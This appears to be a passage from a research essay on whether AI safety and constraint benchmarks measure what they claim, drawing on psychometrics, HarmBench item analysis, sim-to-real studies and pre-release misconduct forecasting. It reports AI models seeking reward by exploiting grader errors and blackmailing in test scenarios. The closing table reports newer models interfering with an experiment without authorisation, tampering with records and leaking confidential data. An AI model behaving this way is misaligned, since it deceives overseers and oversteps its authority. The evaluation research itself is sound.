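More varied training is the standard remedy for shortcuts, but it may also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

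Training in more varied environments can favor a general strategy over habits that work in only one environment. Suppose a training run has 1,000 rounds, spread evenly over 10 environments. A habit that earns reward in only one environment gets reinforced in at most 100 rounds, whereas a strategy that earns reward in every environment can get reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 environments, the maximum for the habit falls to 10 rounds, while the maximum for the general strategy is still 1,000. The general strategy can therefore become dominant even if the model seldom tried it at the start. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, finds this pattern in a toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even when the model rarely reasons that way at first.

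But the intended rule is usually a general strategy too. Honesty also works in every environment whose grader rewards it, so generality alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over honesty. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders make mistakes. If 5% of environments reward a dishonest shortcut, an honest model misses reward there that a reward-seeking model gets.

When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent that ran right lost reward, so training could correct it. The same remedy fails when the aim is to teach a language model honesty rather than reward-seeking. Telling the two apart requires a case in which the grader rewards dishonesty, and training on that case reinforces reward-seeking.

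Varied training still improves behavior. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to their safety environments, and misconduct on the three scenarios fell noticeably faster during training. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness. One open model improved in areas outside its training and on separate alignment tests, but other models improved much less. Neither result rules out reward-seeking, because a model that had learned to produce what graders reward could also do well on these tests.

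Designers should keep diversifying environments, because narrow shortcuts are common and variety removes many of them. They should not expect variety to stop a model from inferring what each grader rewards, and it may even encourage this. Finding and correcting grading errors therefore matters more as the number of environments grows. A developer can also run the test with conflicting beliefs on versions of the model saved before and after adding environments. If the gap widens as benchmark scores rise, some of the improvement may come from the model getting better at guessing what graders reward.

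### What a model's internals can add

Behaviour alone rarely shows which rule produced it, so researchers also look inside models. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Researchers can record these, look for patterns that occur with a behaviour, and change the activations to see whether the behaviour changes.

Interventions of this sort can support a causal claim. Bakman and colleagues found that questions about research data and questions about users' privacy produced similar activations before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the research-data questions shifted the activations for both in a similar direction. When they added the average shift to the activations of a model that had not been fine-tuned, its answers to the privacy questions got worse, while a comparable random shift had much less effect. They then repeated the fine-tuning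 while making the activations for the two kinds of question less similar. Misconduct fell substantially in most cases, although the model still learned most of its training material. These results are fairly good evidence that the similarity caused the failures.

Testers can also use a model's activations to choose test questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful material such as bad medical advice and measured how harmful their answers to other questions became. Answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training data in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged groups of up to 20 questions and reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, so predictions for single questions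 would be less accurate. A tester could still use this distance to find questions that are close to the training data in the model's activations but read nothing like it, a search that Bakman and colleagues describe as difficult.

Findings about one trained model may not hold in another, so a detector that works on one needs to be checked again on the next. Some earlier work suggested that models trained on different harmful datasets share a common direction of misconduct in their activations. Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the directions in models trained on bad medical advice and on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made its behaviour worse.

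Nobody can yet determine which rule a model follows by examining its internals. Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms completely, but now concentrates on uses that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

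Finding a clear representation of the grader in a model's activations would not prove reward-seeking, because a model can represent what the grader rewards without acting on it. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's behaviour did not follow its critic's estimates. A stronger test would combine the two approaches by suppressing whatever represents what the grader rewards in the late version of o3, then checking whether the gap between 87% and 9% closes.

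## Comparing the score with other scores

A researcher who can't tell from behaviour or activations which rule a model follows can still check whether its score is consistent with other scores. Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same rule. Discriminant evidence shows that the score doesn't merely reflect something else, such as general ability. Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary anxiety test had both, since it correlated well with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class.

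### The grid of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure. They treat every test as a combination of a trait, such as honesty, and a method, such as ratings by classmates. The tester measures several traits by several methods and puts the correlation between every pair of scores in a grid. They set four conditions:

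1. Scores for the same trait from different methods correlate substantially.
2. They correlate more strongly than scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. They correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method.
4. The traits are related to one another in the same way, whichever methods measure them.

Tests usually fail the third condition. In a 1937 study of laboratory animals, hunger and thirst scores from an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as high as repeated wheel measurements of the same drive (0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst). But thirst scores from the wheel and from an obstruction box correlated at only 0.33. The wheel probably measured an animal's tendency to run more than its hunger or thirst.

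A well-known test of social intelligence failed to show that social intelligence was a separate trait, because its scores were too closely related to scores on an ordinary mental-ability test. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at least as strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with a part of the mental-ability test that used a similar kind of task.

The methods must also differ enough for their agreement to count as evidence that the agent learned the intended rule. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. If a researcher runs the Half-Cheetah twice on the same track and gets the same violation rate, the result is reliable, but it is no further evidence that the robot has learned the limit.

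### Two rules in two environments

For a constraint benchmark, the trait is having learned a particular rule and the method is the environment. Suppose a researcher tests 40 learning algorithms on two rules, staying out of a marked zone and keeping below a speed limit. Each rule appears in two environments, a maze with a wheeled robot and a track with a legged one. Each score is the share of runs without a violation. The correlations below are invented, and those in brackets are between repeated tests of the same rule in the same environment.

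| | Zone, maze | Speed, maze | Zone, track | Speed, track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone, maze | (0.9) | | | |
| Speed, maze | 0.8 | (0.9) | | |
| Zone, track | 0.2 | 0.1 | (0.9) | |
| Speed, track | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | (0.9) |

The benchmark mostly measures skill in the environment. Scores on different rules in the same environment correlate at 0.8, while scores on the same rule in different environments correlate at only 0.2. A method that does well on the zone rule in the maze will probably do well on the speed rule there too, but its maze result is a poor predictor of its score on the zone rule on the track.

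A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose each score is the sum of four independent parts: general ability, knowledge of the rule, skill in the environment and noise. Two scores then correlate only through the parts they share, so each part's share of the variation follows by subtraction:

$$\text{general}=0.1,\quad \text{rule}=0.2-0.1=0.1,\quad \text{environment}=0.8-0.1=0.7,\quad \text{noise}=1-0.9=0.1$$

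Only a tenth of the variation comes from the rule. "Skill" must also cover lack of skill, because a legged robot that can barely walk may comply with both rules on the track. If the benchmark measured the rules well, the 0.2 and the 0.8 would be closer to being reversed.

The general part is hard to interpret. Campbell and Fiske discuss a set of tests on mechanical and electrical facts, with questions in words and in pictures. In one analysis, a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation and the subject matter for just over 11%. The general factor might be real technical competence or experience with multiple-choice tests, since every question was multiple choice. Similarly, if scores for every rule rose together in every environment, the agents might have learned to respect limits in general, or they might all have been cautious. Researchers would need tests that differ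 more from one another to separate these explanations.

### Item response theory

Correlations between total scores ignore which questions a model passed. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, uses every answer. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model $i$ passes item $j$ is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

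Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when $a_j=1$ and 95% when $a_j=3$. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) points out that negative discrimination is a warning sign, because better systems are then less likely to pass the item.

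A simpler version gives every item the same discrimination. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses it for AI agents, with one number for each agent's capability and one for each task's difficulty. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of passing, such as a student's chance of guessing the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

The formula also shows why saturated tests are of little use. On an item with a difficulty of −4 and a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 0 passes 98.2% of the time and one with an ability of 2 passes 99.8% of the time. On an item with the same discrimination but a difficulty of 1, they pass 27% and 73% of the time.

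For validity, the main use of the theory is to choose between two explanations for an uneven pattern of passes. Models may do worse on some items because those items are harder, or because they measure something else. If one ability is enough, a model's results on some items should predict its results on the rest once the formula has allowed for difficulty. If several abilities are involved, a formula with several should predict better:

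$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d}a_{jk}(\theta_{ik}-b_{jk})\Big)$$

### The HarmBench audit

HELM Safety is a public leaderboard that averages several safety benchmarks into one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a single attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain part of that score. Four of the leaderboard's datasets might measure this attribute. On three of them, AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94, so almost every model passed almost every item. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, separated the models well enough to analyse.

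The audit covers 81 models and 398 HarmBench items. Of the items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 are harmful requests within a longer context, and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models scored each reply on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it the best score.

They hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version of the formula to the rest, and scored its predictions of the hidden part by log-loss. This is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the formula gave to what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave every item a 67% chance of passing would have a log-loss of about 0.63.

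| Formula | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One ability, same discrimination for all items | 0.330 |
| One ability, three-parameter | 0.322 |
| Two to ten abilities, with no item labels | 0.282–0.287 |
| Three abilities: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one per topic of harm | 0.255 |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the case against a single ability. The two-parameter formula, which scored 0.470, includes the simpler one as a special case yet predicted much worse, which suggests that it was hard to fit to so few models. The fair comparison is between the best formula with one ability, at 0.322, and the formula with three named abilities, at 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the actual result rises from 72% to 77%. The improvement is moderate but consistent. The three-ability formula predicted better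 on all five random splits of the data, with fewer fitted numbers (1,039 against 1,275).

Much of the gap seems to come from the copyright items. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on contextual ones, but copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603 respectively. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, since a model that never memorised a song's lyrics can't reproduce them even if it doesn't refuse.

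When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, assuming two abilities still gave better predictions than assuming one on every split, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. They don't take this as proof of two distinct attributes. The full HarmBench score therefore measures more than whether a model refuses harmful requests, though the score on the other 298 items may come close to measuring a single attribute.

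The mixture of item types can greatly affect a comparison between two models. Suppose one model passes all 100 copyright items and 167 of the others, while another fails every copyright item and passes 267 of the others. Both score 67%, but the first refuses 56% of the direct and contextual requests and the second refuses 90%.

### Items that treat developers differently

If a single tendency to refuse determines the results, who built a model shouldn't affect its results on each item once its overall ability is known. Stewart and colleagues checked this with a standard psychometric test for differential item functioning, which compares how members of two groups with the same ability do on each item. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic ones. To find out how large a gap could arise by chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference.

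Among models with similar overall ability, 13 of the 398 items showed a gap between developers too large to be due to chance, or 17 with another statistical method. When models were instead matched on ability for the same type of item, one or two flagged items remained. This would happen if developers' models had different strengths that the overall score averages together. But it isn't proof, because the ability estimate for each type is based partly on the items being tested, so it can hide a real difference between developers.

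A flagged item doesn't mean that one developer's models are safer. Closed models passed 77.6% of items and open models 50.7%, yet the test comparing the two groups flagged no items, because no single item stood out after adjusting for the open models' lower overall ability.

These results depend on the two judges and on the strict standard for a pass. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring. They recommend keeping the kinds of behaviour separate, which takes no extra work when the results for each item are already public.

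### Safety scores that follow capability

The concern that some safety tests measure general ability goes back at least to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The paper combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, the dimension along which the models' results varied most. This score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. The paper then correlated models' ranks on this score with their ranks on each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher means safer.

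| Safety benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text-based games | −0.50 |
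| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability, so a developer could train a bigger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

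The choice of metric can determine how strongly calibration appears to correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, but it combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

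Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test scored at random would correlate with nothing. They worry less about strong negative correlations, because nobody can improve such a score just by building a more capable model. That is fair for their purpose, but a score that correlates with capability at −0.88 tracks it as closely as one that correlates at 0.88, and provides as little information about anything else.

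A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark useless either, since understanding a rule may require ability. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model to adopt a certain personality can shift its safety scores considerably while barely changing its general knowledge scores.

The relation to capability can change direction between environments. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 open models by reinforcement learning to satisfy simulated users, half of whom preferred answers that were bad for them or merely agreed with them. They measured how much more harmful or biased the answers to those users became. The increase was smaller for more capable models when they acted as therapists (a correlation of −0.63),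 but larger when they acted as general advisers (0.90) or discussed politics (0.76). A researcher who used only one of these environments could have concluded that capability reduces such behaviour or that it increases it, depending on the environment.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison so far, covering 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. It groups benchmarks with similar stated aims under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, bias and refusal, and examines whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models alike.

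The main analysis used 48 benchmarks, after excluding four because of saturation and four because the rankings depended on the format of the answer. In one of the latter four, the instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, so a model that followed the instructions was marked wrong on those questions. An analysis of single items used the 37 of the 48 benchmarks whose answers were either right or wrong.

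Capability benchmarks for the same concept agreed consistently, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Correlations among tests of refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content varied widely and were often near zero or negative. A developer can therefore look good or bad on bias depending on which benchmark it reports.

The item analysis supported the same conclusion. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues compared a formula that predicts passes from one shared ability with a formula that uses a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. For benchmarks with the same concept, using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.012 in capability pairs and by 0.032 in safety pairs.

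Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. One kind of question in BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks. Companies often report this score as their only bias result for new models.

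Tests of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) measured different things. Models that scored better on refusal tended to score worse on avoiding over-refusal. Treating the two as separate abilities also improved predictions more than it did for any other pair of concepts, by 0.062. A model that had learned exactly which requests to refuse would do well on both tests. The negative correlation suggests that refusal scores partly reflect how readily a model refuses any request, so developers should report the two scores together.

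Desai and colleagues also found strong effects of method. A test of gender bias agreed more with its sister test of racial bias than with other tests of gender bias. The opposite should hold if the tests measured gender bias. Campbell and Fiske found the same failure with the activity wheel. In a wider comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing an answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues distinguished tests only by whether a language model was the judge, sharing a concept did not predict greater agreement.

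Weak agreement doesn't always mean that a test is bad. Desai and colleagues assigned the concepts themselves, and a concept such as bias may have several parts that needn't rise and fall together. They also didn't remove the influence of general ability, which can make two tests agree for the wrong reason. The standard correction, with $r_{12}$ for the correlation between two tests and $r_{1g}$ and $r_{2g}$ for their correlations with general ability, is

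$$r_{12\cdot g}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1g}\,r_{2g}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1g}^2)(1-r_{2g}^2)}}$$

If two safety tests correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.8 with ability, their correlation after controlling for ability is −0.11. Ability would then account for all the apparent evidence that the tests measure the same thing.

### How few independent models there are

An educational test may have thousands of students, while the HarmBench audit had 81 models. Models from one developer also share data and training methods, so the 81 are closer to a few large groups of related models than to 81 independent ones. With 53 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.75. If the 53 models were so similar that they provided only as much information as 11 independent ones, the interval would be 0 to 0.88.

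Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families of models when they calculated the uncertainty of their correlations. They also got similar results for models released before and after October 2024, so their findings are less likely to be specific to one generation. This can't show how later models will behave, though. The HarmBench audit has the same limitation, since many of its models are from 2024 and 2025.

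### Constraint-learning benchmarks

Searches found no similar analysis of benchmarks for safe or constrained reinforcement learning that uses either a grid of rules and environments or item response theory, though one may exist under another name. *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents and Humans With Difficulty-Conditioned Generators* (2023) applies item response theory to agents and environments, but models rewards rather than rule violations.

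The violation rates that Liu and colleagues published for four methods allow a crude check. The Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker robots have the same limit at x = −3. Across the four methods, the violation rates for the three pairs of robots correlate at 0.29, 0.04 and −0.57. The two highway tasks have different rules in the same environment, and their violation rates correlate at 0.89.

This resembles the invented example, but four methods are too few to establish a pattern. Only one method broke the Ant's limit, so correlations with the Ant mean almost nothing. The highway correlation falls to 0.48 without GACL, whose car often left the road and broke both rules less often. This illustrates how a fault in one environment can make tests of two rules agree.

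Studies of reward suggest that how algorithms compare depends heavily on the environment. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared algorithms on two versions of the Hopper, a simulated robot task, and found that conclusions from one version did not carry over to the other. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), the algorithm that ranked first across all 57 datasets lost first place in about 25% of random selections of 10 datasets and 15% of selections of 20. Liu and colleagues' benchmark has seven tasks, fewer than either selection. Rankings that include safety can be unstable too. In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of industrial planning problems with constraints, no algorithm was best in every environment.

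A proper grid of constraints and environments is feasible. *CRAX* (2026), a fast benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, already includes five types of constraint: hazards, speed, height, contact with the ground and boundaries. A researcher could put at least two of these in each of several environments, train agents with a few dozen methods and settings, and publish each run's violations and task success.

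### When tests agree on the wrong rule

Even a perfect grid can't show which rule the agents have learned. Suppose better learning methods only teach robots more firmly never to run backwards. Violation rates on the Half-Cheetah, the Ant and the Walker would then rise and fall together, because the forbidden region is behind the robot in all three. This agreement would look like convergent evidence that the robots had learned the limit at −3, although none of them had.

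Campbell and Fiske's advice to measure with very different methods helps only if at least one of the differences separates the intended rule from its rivals. For example, a test could place a reward behind the robot on permitted ground. If the training methods with the fewest violations also produced the robots that most often refused this reward, the negative correlation would be evidence that the robots had not learned the intended rule. There is similar evidence for language models when those that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones.

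A correlation also describes differences between agents, so it can't show what any one agent has learned. If every test in a grid rewards honesty, a reward-seeking language model will score as well as an honest one on all of them, and the tests' scores will still correlate.

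## Checking whether the score predicts behaviour in use

Tests that agree with one another may all fail to measure whether an agent has learned the intended rule, so researchers also have to look at what agents do outside the tests. A benchmark's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast an outcome measured later or elsewhere. Psychologists call that outcome the criterion. In Cronbach and Meehl's example of an employer, the criterion was job performance.

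Most people who look at a violation rate want to know what will happen when they use the agent. A good forecast wouldn't prove that the agent has learned the intended rule, because an agent with a rival rule may also comply in use.

### How to run the study

The procedure is simple to describe:

1. Choose the criterion and write down how to measure it, for example how often per 1,000 hours a robot enters a marked zone.
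2. Score a group of agents on the benchmark and record a forecast for each.
3. Observe the same agents in use, ideally with observers who don't know the scores.
4. Relate the outcomes to the forecasts, and check whether the forecasts beat a simple guess, such as "the same rate as last year's version".

A researcher has to choose the criterion before seeing the outcomes, because otherwise she can pick an outcome that fits the score. If she checks 20 outcomes unrelated to the score, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of seeming related to it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

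Benchmark scores can correlate highly with performance in use and still be too high or too low. In the diabetes study, the seven algorithms that worked in training kept roughly the same order on new patients (a correlation of 0.88), although all of them did worse.

### What limits the correlation

Chance affects both the benchmark score and the criterion, and this puts a ceiling on how well one can predict the other. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation between agents that reflects real differences. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then

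$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{score}}\times\text{rel}_{\text{criterion}}}$$

If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a perfect underlying correlation would produce an observed correlation of only √0.3, or about 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.40 would therefore suggest an underlying correlation of about 0.73.

Reliabilities this low can easily arise. Suppose the true violation rates of a group of agents average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a tester gives each agent 50 runs, the reliability of the measured rate is only about 0.6 because of chance variation. If she then observes each agent 35 times in use, the reliability of the criterion is 0.5. With 500 runs in the test and 500 in use, the ceiling on the correlation between the two measured rates rises to 0.93.

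Disagreement between judges adds more noise. Caban proposes that their agreement should be at least 0.80 for any score used to decide whether to deploy a system.

A saturated test can't predict differences between models. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that four models of the GPT-5 series all had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts about extremism. In real conversations, however, the rate of extremist replies was 0.1 per 100,000 for the first model, 2.0 for the second, 0.8 for the third and 4.6 for the fourth.

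Selection has a similar but milder effect. Companies release systems that pass their tests, so nobody sees how the ones that failed behave in use. If the true correlation between score and behaviour in use is 0.6 across all systems, but the scores of the released ones vary half as much, the correlation among the released systems falls to about 0.35.

Rare violations also take a long time to observe. If a robot breaks its limit once per 1,000 hours on average, an observer needs to watch it for about 3,000 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between that robot and one with twice the rate, at the usual 5% significance level, the observer would need to watch each for about 23,500 hours, or nearly three years of continuous operation.

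### From simulated robots to real ones

Robotics researchers have studied whether test scores predict real performance more than most researchers have, because they train robots in simulators and want the results to hold on hardware. For *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory in 3D and had nine agents navigate around obstacles in the real room and in its virtual copy. They correlated the agents' simulated performance with their real performance.

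With the simulator settings of a well-known 2019 competition, the correlation between success rates in simulation and in reality was only 0.18. For a second measure, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in the opposite order in reality. The main cause was that the simulator let robots slide along walls they hit. The agents had learned to cut corners by scraping past obstacles, but a real robot stops when it touches a wall.

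After Kadian and colleagues adjusted a few simulator settings, the correlations rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the second measure, and the number of swapped pairs fell to 5. They chose the settings that gave high correlations on these same nine agents, so the correlations would probably be lower for new agents. With only nine agents, the estimates are also imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95% interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, and the one around 0.18 from −0.55 to 0.75. The sliding is better evidence than either correlation, because it explains why the competition's scores did not predict behaviour in use.

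*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) later found an even larger contrast. Scores on a general benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real-robot results, so methods that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on the robots. The correlation was 0.895 for a simulation built to resemble the real set-up.

Scores from recent simulators correlate strongly with results from real robots. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and those from 752 real tasks of picking up an object. It had fewer real trials for opening and closing things, and those correlations were positive but much less certain. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physical scene with a neural network that generates what the robot would see next. Across eight policies, its scores correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard of real robots, and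 the correlation rose with more trials and more varied scenes.

*WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for three tasks, but its data points include the same four methods at several levels of difficulty. Part of that correlation may arise only because the harder versions are harder in both settings.

A simulator can also rank policies well but overestimate their performance. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), four methods did slightly better in simulation than on the real robot, although the correlations were strong on all four tasks. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports the mean maximum rank violation as well as correlation. For each policy, researchers find the policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and take the largest gap in real performance. They then average these gaps across all policies. Swapping two policies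 with real success rates of 60% and 30% therefore raises the score much more than swapping two with rates of 60% and 61%.

The real trials are usually the less reliable side of the comparison. PolaRiS uses 20 real trials per policy in each of six environments, and a policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 could have a true success rate from about 30% to 70%. *X2Real* (2026) points out that laboratories have few robots and use different hardware and procedures, so one laboratory's results are hard for another to reproduce. Matching individual real runs to simulated ones is harder still. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that many policies contain deliberate randomness, so the same policy may act differently in the real run and the matching simulation.

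All these correlations concern how well robots do a task, not how often they break a constraint. Violations are harder to predict because they are rarer than task failures and often depend on details of contact and braking. The sliding robots, for example, had learned to treat walls as harmless because walls did no harm in their simulator.

### Forecasting misconduct before release

The closest thing to a full prediction study for language models comes from OpenAI. Williams and colleagues reasoned that the conversations people already have are the best guide to how a new model will behave. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. After release, the same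 grader scored real conversations with the new model. The data covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They later improved the method and registered new forecasts, still before looking at the outcomes. This is much better than the field's usual practice.

The main result is a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misconduct are always common and others always rare, so forecasting no change also gives a high correlation. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88, and the previous model's rates do so at 0.87. In the registered test of this point, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than the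 previous model's rates (p = 0.66).

The method did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In 27 comparisons of disallowed content, it got the direction right 20 times, against 16 for the test with difficult prompts. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was right 12 times and the difficult-prompt test 7 times. Three of that test's six misses were for extremism, where its result stayed at zero. A developer can't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so the results for all 27 comparisons are a fairer guide to what she could expect, though the large changes are the ones she most needs to know about.

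Some models use a web browser as a calculator and behave as if they had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, far below the real rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

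The same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it misses some kind of deception, it will miss it in both, and the forecast will look accurate. Having independent readers grade a sample of real conversations would make the criterion stronger. The conversation data also leaves out business customers, programmers who use the model through their own software, and everyone who doesn't share their data.

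Replaying conversations gets harder when a model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the computer's responses, with access to the original code and records of past commands. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the simulator didn't have the code and records, this happened only 11.6% of the time.

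Outsiders can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often models misbehave in real use. The predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average and correlated with the real rates at 0.65. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misconduct most closely tied to agents than for the rest. WildChat contains little agent work, so forecasts based on it miss situations that arise in that work.

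Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, bounds a related gap, between a model's results on a fixed collection of replies and its results on replies it writes itself. For a failure rate, the gap is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of replies, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Even with a distance of 0.1, a model could have no failures in the test and fail 10% of the time in use. This bound is too loose to help with failure rates of a few per 100,000, so testers have to measure the model's own replies.

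Simulating users can also distort a test. Caban cites a study in which a retail customer-service agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Hard tasks also looked harder with simulated customers than with real people, and moderately difficult tasks looked easier.

### A perfect score and a new scenario

Anthropic's blackmail test shows how much depends on which behaviour a score is checked against. According to Kutasov and colleagues, who used the test in their training experiments, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on it, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed somebody in up to 96% of runs. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) then tested newer models in other simulated workplaces. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which each model misbehaved.

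| Model | Interfered with an experiment without authorisation | Tampered with company records | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In the experiment scenario, the Claude models objected to the experiment and blocked or changed it without permission, but they disclosed every intervention to the team.

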